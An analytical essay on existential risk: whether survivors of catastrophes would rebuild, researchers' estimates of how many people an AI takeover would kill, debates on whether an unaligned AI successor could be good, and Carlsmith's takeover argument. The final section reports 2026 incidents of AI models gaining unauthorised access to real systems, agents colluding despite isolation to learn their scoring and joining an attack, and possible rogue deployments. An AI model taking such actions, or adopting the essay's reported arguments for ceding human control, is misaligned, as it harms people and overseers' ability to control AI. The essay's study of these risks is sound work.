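Judging by the forecasts, most people who have thought hard about nuclear war and pandemics expect humanity to survive even an unprecedented disaster. It is much less certain whether one in 50 such disasters would kill everyone, or one in seven.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

An irreversible collapse could be almost as bad for the long-run future as extinction, and might be more likely. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum essay, suggests that such a collapse could therefore deserve more attention than extinction.

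Very few people have studied what would happen to the survivors of a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject, and that Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, she considers three disasters and asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation.

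The mildest of these kills half of humanity, five times the tournament's threshold, but leaves roads and buildings intact. Rodriguez thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely in this case, very unlikely if 90% die and a nuclear winter follows, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

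If this is right, almost all of the danger comes from the most extreme disasters. Suppose that of every 100 disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, 99 carry no risk of extinction and one leaves about 10,000 survivors, who die out half the time. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.5%. If two in 100 were that extreme, it would be 1%, and we can't learn whether the right number is one or two by studying how people survive.

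Rodriguez's optimism depends on the survivors finding food. At first they could live on what was already in shops and warehouses, which Rodriguez expects to last them between one and ten years. Before it ran out, they would have to start farming, fishing or hunting. Between one and two billion people already grow their own food, and Rodriguez expects that after the mildest disaster more than 50 million of them would have the skills and supplies to keep doing so.

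But skills learned in one place may not work in another. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died after becoming stranded in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Farmers in a nuclear winter might face a similar problem because their own climate would have changed. Rodriguez describes the whole study as a first step, and spent only five to ten hours researching how people would manage without modern food, water and power systems, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

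The argument also assumes that scattered groups would not all fail together. If eight million survivors were split into 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that groups so large would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

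Whether the groups' fates are independent matters more here than how many groups there are. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, whether there are eight groups or 8,000. Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. A drought or a local war would usually affect only one region, but a virus designed to spread might affect many.

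Pathogens are therefore the hardest case for this argument. The superforecasters' ratio for engineered pathogens is about seven times their ratio for natural ones, although both are small. Survivors could protect themselves by keeping apart, but Rodriguez worries that each group might then become too small to last. A population needs somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people to stay genetically healthy. Falling below that number makes extinction more likely, but not certain.

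People might also survive a catastrophe but fail to rebuild an industrial civilisation. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that they probably would rebuild, even if 99% of humanity died. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, according to A Happier World, a video series that summarises the argument. Unlike people then, they would have machines to copy, libraries to read and probably a few engineers and chemists. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans but did little to hold back Europe's economy or technology. Hiroshima regained its population within ten years of the atomic bomb.

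Hiroshima is weak evidence about a global collapse, because the rest of Japan and the world could still help. Rome may be a better comparison. It declined in the fifth century and did not regain its peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years later. That is a very long time for the people living through it, but short compared with the future humanity might have.

A slow recovery leaves more time for another disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to this one that the usual way of keeping them apart no longer worked.

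Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance that natural causes, mainly disease, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 1%. If that rate held, the chance of another such disaster would be under 3% during a 200-year recovery and about 17% during a 1,400-year one. People without modern medicine would face a higher risk from disease, but they would also have fewer laboratories and missiles to harm themselves with, at least until they rebuilt them. Repeated shocks are a serious objection if recovery takes millennia, but a much weaker one if it takes a few generations.

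Lost resources could slow recovery. Our ancestors industrialised with coal that lay near the surface, and much of it is gone, which MacAskill accepts is a problem. A Happier World's summary concludes that 80 million people would find it incredibly hard to industrialise without that coal, since renewable energy might be difficult to produce at first. But so few people would need much less fuel than we do, and they could take metal from abandoned cities instead of mining it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society wouldn't have to reproduce today's technology or institutions to count as recovered. It could take a different and slower route, provided it kept a viable future open.

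Neither Rodriguez's cases nor MacAskill's examples cover a disaster in the middle of a race to build advanced AI. The arguments that humanity would recover assume that survivors have decades or centuries to rebuild. If a tenth of humanity died in a war, most data centres and research teams might still be working a year later, and the governments that controlled them would trust each other even less. The survivors could have to decide how much power to give AI systems long before they had recovered.

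### What a survivable disaster could change

A disaster could affect the long-run future even if humanity survived and rebuilt. Haydn Belfield, who has written on collapse and recovery, argues in a comment on A Happier World's summary that a civilisational collapse is unlikely to lead to either extinction or permanent collapse. Belfield thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

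A disaster could ruin the long-run future without destroying civilisation. Governments take emergency powers in wars and pandemics, and some might never give them up. Frightened people may come to accept cruelty towards outsiders, or a ruler who promises order, and teach their children to do the same. A country that had lost many of its doctors, officials and soldiers would also have a strong reason to hand their work to AI systems before anyone knew whether those systems were safe. If the systems did not share human aims, the catastrophe would have led to an AI takeover.

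Disasters can also frighten people into being more careful. Convergence Analysis gives the example of greater caution about dangerous research, but says the effects of a collapse on later risks are hard to predict. After the First World War, governments founded the League of Nations to prevent another war, but fascists also took power in Italy and Germany within 15 years. A pandemic might persuade governments to control dangerous biology without making them any more careful about AI. A war that destroyed chip factories could delay advanced AI and give safety researchers more time, even if the survivors were no more cautious about AI than before.

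Reform seems most likely after a disaster large enough to alarm governments but small enough to leave them able to act. Reform also depends on people finding out what went wrong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the threat of blame can discourage people from creating risks, but can also encourage them to hide what they did.

A disaster's indirect effects could easily outweigh the chance that it causes immediate extinction. Suppose that without the disaster, the long-run future has a 20% chance of going badly, counting every kind of bad outcome. The disaster has a 2% chance of causing immediate extinction, and if humanity survives, the risk rises to 24%. The total risk is then 2% + 98% × 24%, or 25.5%, so the disaster has an effect strength of 5.5 percentage points. If reforms instead cut the risk after survival to 16%, the total falls to 17.7% and the effect strength is −2.3 points.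 The disaster would then make the long-run future safer, despite killing hundreds of millions of people. A change of four points in either direction is modest for a 20% risk, and no available evidence rules out either one.

Ord's estimates suggest that the indirect harm is larger than the direct harm, at least for war. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over about a century at one in six and attributes a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war. But in Hadshar's compilation of forecasts, Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war is only 0.1%. Engineered pathogens released during a war could account for some of the other 1.6 points, and the rest would have to come from the war's effects on the surviving world.

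## What an AI takeover would do to the long-run future

The survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic could still decide for themselves what to rebuild, but after an AI takeover people's prospects would depend mostly on the AI systems' goals. Several researchers have asked how bad the result would be if a takeover succeeded, leaving aside how likely that is. Nobody has observed a takeover, so their conclusions rest on argument rather than measurement, even when they are given as percentages.

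### How many people would die

The most detailed estimate is by Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time and kill about half of all living people on average. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

He defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions, and extinction as every human dying within 300 years as a result. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into very different people without their consent, but as alive if they willingly move their minds onto computers.

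The largest danger in the estimate is industrial expansion. An AI with unlimited power might build so much machinery that the oceans boiled, even if it bore humans no ill will. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to keep people alive. He gives an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight motive to do so, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The chance that such a motive would exist and be enough is therefore 85% times 80%, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also allows a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and some chance that the AI would not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he estimates that expansion would kill a large share of humanity in about 25% of takeovers and everyone in 15%.

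An AI might also want to kill or remake people as an end in itself, perhaps because humans feature so heavily in its training that it develops strong preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, and estimates an 8% chance that this motive leads to many people being killed and a 4% chance that it leads to everyone being killed.

The remaining deaths come from the seizure of power. A weaker AI has more reason to kill people during a takeover, because they could still threaten it. Failed takeover attempts by other AI systems might also kill many people. If expansion doesn't wipe out humanity, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

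The three extinction figures add up to 24%, or about 25%. (If they were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22%, so overlap makes little difference.) In the other 75% of takeovers, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average. Expected deaths are therefore 25% + 75% × 35%, or about 51% of humanity.

If this is roughly right, a takeover is much more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even the experts in the 2022 tournament, who were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, put the total chance of extinction from those two causes this century below 2%. Because that baseline is so low, takeover would have an effect strength of well over 20 percentage points for extinction alone.

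### The price of keeping people alive

The estimate relies heavily on the premise that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity. Greenblatt thinks the main effect would be to delay the AI, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, so an AI that started later would reach fewer of them, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control.

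In the comments on Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano similarly estimated the share of resources needed at between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on preserving nature or honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano concluded that a takeover had perhaps a 50% chance of killing billions of people, which matches the proportion in his 2023 breakdown.

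An AI that took over could have a slight motive to keep humans alive, either from its training or because other parties wanted humans to survive. For example, it might meet aliens who would trade something for living humans. Some researchers also take seriously "acausal trade", in which agents that can never communicate cooperate by each predicting what the other would do in return.

But an AI that cared slightly about people might still do little for them. Greenblatt points out that it could keep people in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the biosphere. It might be too impatient to wait a month for their sake, or never act on such a small priority. Competition could also give each AI system a stronger reason not to wait, because expanding a few days sooner might decide which of them wins a war, even though it makes almost no difference to what they can gain in total. Christiano thought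 such conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of his argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about humans even a little. The reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about humans in the right way, it probably would not have taken over. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5%, slight care prevents death by expansion only 10% of the time. Greenblatt estimates that three in five of the expansions that kill a large share of humanity kill everyone. At that rate, expansion alone would cause extinction in 54% of takeovers, so changing this one guess more than doubles the total chance of extinction.

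Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend even a little on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise prefer that humans survive, other things being equal, and still choose an extra galaxy over their survival every time.

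Greenblatt replied that by slight care he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources. He thinks this is a natural way for minds to work, since even people who try to do as much good as possible would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

This disagreement depends on how an AI values large quantities. An AI that values the billionth galaxy as much as the first would save humanity only if doing so were worth more to it than a galaxy. A tiny amount of care would be enough if the billionth galaxy added almost nothing, or if the AI had scruples about whoever is already there. Humans mostly have goals of the second kind, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would. Greenblatt, writing under Soares's essay, first put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, then revised his estimate to a 20% chance that more than 99% of people would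 die.

### The case that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

The first part of their case is that a superintelligence indifferent to humans would have good reasons to kill them. Soares points out that living things contain energy it could use, and that enclosing the Sun to collect its light would freeze Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, calls this the strongest part. Greenblatt also accepts that an indifferent AI with all the power would kill everyone.

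Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore show that the AI would be indifferent, or close to it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that needing so little would not be enough to keep people safe. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault will not give a stranger $77 unless he wants to, even though it is a tiny part of his wealth.

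People might not be able to secure their survival through trade either. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both continue to exist. When cars arrived, many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would survive only if they remained useful or if the AI cared about them in particular. They don't expect people to remain useful. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* gives the example of chess, in which a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone.

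In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very few of the ways an AI could care about humans would be the right way. An AI's preferences would affect one another, so an AI that liked having humans around might want to change them first, just as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI might also grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or hold humanity to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

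Arnault's $77 is a good argument against the view that an AI would spare us just because doing so would take few of its resources. It doesn't refute Greenblatt, who argues that the AI would probably want to use those resources to spare us. The argument about small targets is a better reply to him, but it lists ways an AI's care for us could go wrong without establishing how often it would. People also survive in several of its examples, such as the one where humanity is stuck forever with the morals of the 2020s, which is a bad future but not extinction.

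Soares's replies to Christiano are milder than the book's title. He wrote that he was not highly confident that humanity would be denied a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something rather like humans, but he would not count an "optimized" copy of humanity as survival. Greenblatt's definition of death also includes drastic changes that people haven't agreed to, so terminology explains only part of the gap between his 25% and the book's near-certainty. The rest comes from disagreement about how often an AI that cared about something like humans would care about the people who exist.

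*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are unfalsifiable. The complaint also applies to more hopeful estimates such as Greenblatt's 85%, which can't be checked against a superintelligence either.

### Almost nobody or almost everybody

The researcher John-Clark Levin has a different objection to Greenblatt's estimate. He expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, so the AI would either lose early or have to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also hold deaths down until they fail, and deaths can then rise suddenly. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board.

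Across all futures, with or without a takeover, Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity dies out or that only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If a takeover happens, his expected death toll is about 89% of people.

The airliner comparison is weak in one respect, because an AI could choose how many people to kill, whereas nobody chooses the speed and angle of a crash. The Black Death also shows that a plague can kill much of a population without killing everyone. But Levin is probably right that middling death tolls are less likely than the extremes.

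This doesn't contradict Greenblatt's averages, since an average of 35% could mean that about a third of those takeovers kill nearly everyone and the rest kill hardly anybody. The disagreement is about how often the AI would resort to extermination. Levin's 29% and Greenblatt's 25% also aren't directly comparable as estimates of extinction, because Levin's includes futures in which a remnant of humanity survives in a zoo.

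### Why survival might not be enough

Greenblatt thinks it should make little difference to most people's decisions whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because he is considering what could become of all the stars and galaxies that a civilisation from Earth might eventually reach.

Suppose an AI left humanity a billionth of those resources and did nothing worthwhile with the rest. If the value of the future is proportional to the amount of resources used well, 99.9999999% of that value would be lost, and killing the survivors would destroy only the remaining billionth. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly call it a cosmic-scale tragedy for humanity to end up in a "terrarium", even if the people inside are happy.

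Someone who mainly wants their children to live would think the terrarium far better than extinction. One of Soares's readers objected that most people are like this, and that it would be misleading to frighten them with talk of certain death if the real loss was distant galaxies. Soares replied that many would realise on reflection that they cared about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families, which may be right but is a guess.

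Value also need not grow in proportion to resources. If a few billion good lives on one planet already achieve, say, half of what a future could be worth, then a takeover that leaves that many people living well but without control loses at most half. The dispute about survivors depends almost entirely on how we choose to relate value to resources, and forecasts of AI behaviour can't settle that choice.

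### Could an AI-run future be good?

Even if the galaxies matter most, a takeover is a great loss only if the AI does something much worse with them than people would have. Christiano has considered when an "unaligned" AI, one that doesn't try to do what humans want, might still be a good successor. He counts it as one if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor has to produce a future at least 90% as good as an aligned AI would.

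Christiano argues that an AI could suffer or flourish, and so deserve kind treatment, yet still want something worthless. Sympathetic people may confuse whether an AI deserves kindness with whether the world it wants is a good one. People who look forward to humanity's artificial descendants tend to compare them to children, but Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. He also worries that developers will be able to make an AI seem sympathetic whatever its goals are.

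Christiano uses a version of the golden rule to argue that some unaligned AI could pass the test. If many civilisations face the same danger, each might want the others to hand over control to a decent stranger rather than risk extinction. His most extreme example is to simulate the evolution of a whole civilisation, check whether its members would do the same for others, and give them control if they would. He calls the scheme completely insane as well as impractical, and uses it only to show that an unaligned AI isn't necessarily worthless.

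Christiano guessed that an AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25% of the value lost by building an unaligned one, though he thought further study might lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%. The remaining 75% loss would count as an existential catastrophe only on Greaves's lower threshold of 50%. Christiano would still much prefer an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking before making an irreversible choice.

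In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most well-being or satisfied preferences, no matter whose they are. On this view, a person's desire for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's desire for another paperclip, and satisfying either could be good for the one who has it. An AI that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty world. Barnett concludes that making AI share human preferences is "plausibly" about neutral for a total utilitarian.

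If only conscious experience counts, this requires the AI systems to be conscious. Barnett thinks they may well be. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may not be very rare. He also expects AI systems trained on human writing to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable. And humans might not do much better, since few try to increase total happiness and most would spend new wealth on themselves and their families.

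Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Barnett that minds unlike ours can matter. They say in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities* that they want a future with many strange kinds of people, human or otherwise. But they argue that most possible minds would not want this variety, and that the first superintelligence could prevent anyone else from creating it. Soares illustrates the danger with a story in which an AI burns up Earth and several young alien civilisations, then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, with no conscious being anywhere to watch them.

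Barnett's argument succeeds against anyone who prefers human values merely because they are human, but it is a much weaker reason to be relaxed about a takeover. The octopus case makes conscious AI more plausible. But an AI civilisation might still contain few conscious beings, or those beings might suffer, in which case their consciousness would make the future worse.

Human control also has value because it keeps a choice open. A reader suggested that people could stay in charge for now and hand over control later if AI systems turned out to deserve it. Barnett answered that this seems cautious only to someone who thinks human values are special, because each generation of humans will be replaced anyway, by either the next generation or AI. His answer is strongest if people would never use the option wisely. But people who stay in control can still change their minds about AI, which a permanent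 takeover would prevent.

Barnett thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and that aligned AI is clearly valuable for people living today. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about what comes after today's people.

### If a person seized power instead

Barnett's argument concerns the unaligned AI systems that people are likely to build. A system that takes over might be much worse than average, and so might a human who uses AI to take over. Tom Davidson compares these two cases in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note that Forethought, its publisher, describes as rough.

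Davidson first compares the average character of humans and AIs. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty when they could get away with it, and people still gain from bad behaviour during their lives. Developers can watch an AI far more closely and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson found the AI models of early 2025 more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and expected future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

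But the humans or AI systems that take over would not be a random sample. Davidson worries that AI values could vary more widely than human ones, so the worst AI systems would be further from the average. Suppose moral character follows a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If anyone below −2 would seize power, the AI systems that do so average about −3.6 and the humans about −2.4, even though AI systems are better on average.

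Davidson then argues that this picture is too simple, because whether someone seizes power may depend less on what they want the world to become than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI might have fairly good aims but lack that respect. A takeover would then be strong evidence that its developers had failed to make it accept human control, but only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. If power-seeking were unrelated to aims, the AI systems in the example would keep their average of 1.

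Davidson expects that a human who seized power would probably be self-obsessed and manipulative, with little conscience. Such people often behave badly because it gets them what they want, and a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to hurt others. But a human ruler could also be sadistic or vengeful, and would then inflict suffering for its own sake. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have these traits, particularly since developers will try not to encourage them. Levin's observations weaken that contrast, because he thinks that when current AI systems defy people, they are often acting out a malicious or unhinged persona.

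Davidson also gives competence a lot of weight. An AI able to take over the world would probably be clever enough to avoid terrible mistakes, such as carrying out a foolish threat or mishandling a dangerous technology. A human ruler might make such mistakes, although one who followed an AI's advice could do as well as the AI.

Davidson's most serious objection to his own argument is that pleasant chatbots may be a poor guide to later systems. Developers increasingly train AI on programming, research and other tasks that a computer can mark automatically. This rewards persistence and efficiency, and an AI that learned to value little else might use the future for something almost worthless. Davidson expects some training in good behaviour to continue, so he thinks such an AI could waste much of the future but still create a lot of value. He also accepts that a superintelligence might come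 to understand the world so differently that its values became alien to us, but adds that human values have changed as people learned more and would keep changing.

He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human takeover. He is convincing that the worst humans are very bad, since there have been many of them. His argument that AI systems would be better is less convincing, because it uses the behaviour of AI that has not seized power to predict how AI would behave after seizing it.

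Even so, Davidson's comparison shows that the risk a takeover adds depends on who would be in charge without it. In the earlier example, where 80% of takeovers end badly, takeover added 60 percentage points to the risk of a bad future. If the alternative is a despot whose rule ends badly 70% of the time, takeover adds 10 points. If the despot's rule ends badly 90% of the time, takeover lowers the risk by 10 points.

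The reversal also depends on which bad outcome we have in mind. A human despot would presumably want to stay alive and would probably want subjects, so an AI takeover would still carry a higher risk of extinction than tyranny would. It would also end human control, if rule by one person counts as human control. An AI takeover would be better than tyranny only in the quality of the future, and only if the AI's aims were good enough or the despot's bad enough. The despot's influence might also end with their death, unless they found a way to make the regime permanent.

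## The evidence that an AI takeover is likely

The likelihood of an AI takeover is a separate question from how bad it would be. It depends on whether people will build AI systems able to take power, whether those systems would try to take it, and whether they would succeed and keep it. Good evidence for one of these conditions may not support the others. For example, an AI that breaks into a bank's computers has shown that it can hack, but not that it would try to take over a country.

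### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, engineering or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did.

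| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
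| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. On the third, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to give an AI exactly the right goals, but he thought that ordinary testing would reveal many problems and that companies afraid of lawsuits or regulators would hesitate to release a system they didn't trust. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about the damage done by six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the disempowerment of everyone.

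Carlsmith called his 5% estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%.

The first two probabilities now look too low. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's (2026) look back at the first year of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes AI agents that can do programming jobs lasting hours, and an Anthropic model that by March 2026 could hack as well as a nation state. Companies plainly want to build such systems. If we treat the first two premises as certain and leave the other four unchanged, the product rises from 5% to about 10%. Recent progress in AI can't raise it further unless it is also evidence about the systems' aims or about how well people would resist them.

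### Does multiplying many steps bias the answer?

Many people dislike giving very high probabilities, so adding steps to an argument tends to lower the probability they give its conclusion. If six steps are each 99% certain, the conclusion should get 94%, but a cautious forecaster who caps each step at 90% gets 53%. Splitting the same argument into 12 steps, still at 90% each, would reduce the forecast to 28%.

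Carlsmith acknowledged this problem. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader said the world looked like one where AI would cause an existential catastrophe, so the report's conclusion, about 94% confidence that it wouldn't, suggested a mistake in the method. Carlsmith replied that estimating the probability of catastrophe directly also has a danger, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong.

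Another reader pointed out that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. A long list of routes to disaster can also mislead forecasters. If there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 10%. A forecaster who gives each route 5% because its story is vivid will get about 40%.

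In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI, all of which must fail for AI to destroy us. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to do so, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI is built anyway, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

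This way of dividing the problem makes the optimist explain what will save us, but it doesn't remove the bias. Someone who won't give any defence less than a 20% chance of working, if the earlier ones have failed, can never put the risk above 41%. Someone who won't give any defence more than a 50% chance can never put it below 6%. (Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and don't count a mere loss of political control as destruction, so their question isn't quite Carlsmith's.)

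### What should we compare AI with?

Forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried this for superhuman AI by collecting several "reference classes", groups of past events or known dangers that it might resemble. These are some of the resulting estimates of the chance of extinction within 50 years.

| If superhuman AI is like… | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
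|---|---|---|
| a new and much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 67% |
| earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.056% |

The first average is more than a thousand times the last. Freitas-Groff also calculated geometric means, which give less weight to the largest numbers. This reduces the average for the species comparison from 6.7% to 0.5%.

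The estimated chance that a new invention will cause human extinction depends heavily on how we count past inventions. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, but a few safe inventions don't prove that the next one will be safe. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical starting assumption, under which the next threatening invention has a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) of causing extinction if the previous n did not. That probability is about 6% if we count seven broad categories of threatening invention, and about 0.6% if we split the same history into 80 separate inventions.

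Freitas-Groff's estimates for extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six. The estimates for how much of humanity's resources AI would control are much higher, between 5% and 60%. This share isn't quite the probability of a takeover, because AI might control many resources with our approval and for our benefit. Freitas-Groff expects the existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two ranges.

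Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps offering the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. That is fair, but the comparisons differ on the points in dispute. Whether an AI is more like a new species or an ordinary invention depends on whether it pursues its own goals, so choosing the right class with confidence would require settling much of the argument first.

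### When evidence is weak

Evidence about takeover is weak if we would be about as likely to see it whether the risk was 2% or 50%, so even a perfectly documented event can be weak evidence.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little. Let E be the evidence. Then

odds after E = odds before E × P(E given 50% risk) / P(E given 2% risk).

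Suppose we think it equally likely that we live in a world where the risk of takeover is 50% and one where it is 2%. Our overall estimate is then 26%. Now we learn that an AI agent has broken its developer's rules. If this had a 95% chance of happening in the dangerous world and an 80% chance in the safer one, it was about 1.19 times as likely in the dangerous world. The probability that we live in the dangerous world therefore rises from 50% to 54%, and our estimate of the risk rises from 26% to 28%.

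Ten such pieces of evidence would raise the estimate to about 43%, but only if they were independent. Ten incidents with the same cause, such as a flaw in how a company trains its models, are only slightly stronger evidence than a single incident.

We would have learned more if no agent had ever broken the rules. On the same figures, the chance of that was 5% in the dangerous world and 20% in the safer one, so our estimate would have fallen from 26% to about 12%. A sceptic can therefore be right that rule-breaking proves little, even though its absence would have been a good argument for scepticism.

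### What AI agents did in 2026

AI systems have now pursued aims that nobody intended, both in the laboratory and outside it. In four incidents, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them real access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

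Four in 481 million understates how often models misbehave when they have the chance, because most of the records offered no such chance. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a second look. Claude reviewed those records itself, so it may have missed any behaviour it tends to excuse.

The models' motives are also hard to judge, because the models believed they were in a simulation and their task was to break into a simulated computer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes their behavior partly to the faulty setup and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

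In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their work would be scored. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe such groups choosing leaders, acquiring resources and putting pressure on one another.

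This is better evidence than a single agent breaking a rule, since fewer people who thought the risk was low would have predicted cooperation on this scale. If it had a 60% chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 30% chance in the safer one, an estimate of 26% would rise to about 41%. But the agents were trying to do well in a test, and we can't tell from the attack whether they would have wanted power after the test.

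In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judged that AI agents working inside the companies that build them plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which AI runs without the company's permission. Starting one is closer to the start of a takeover than cheating in a test is, but it is still a long way from keeping one going while a company, and then a government, tries to shut it down.

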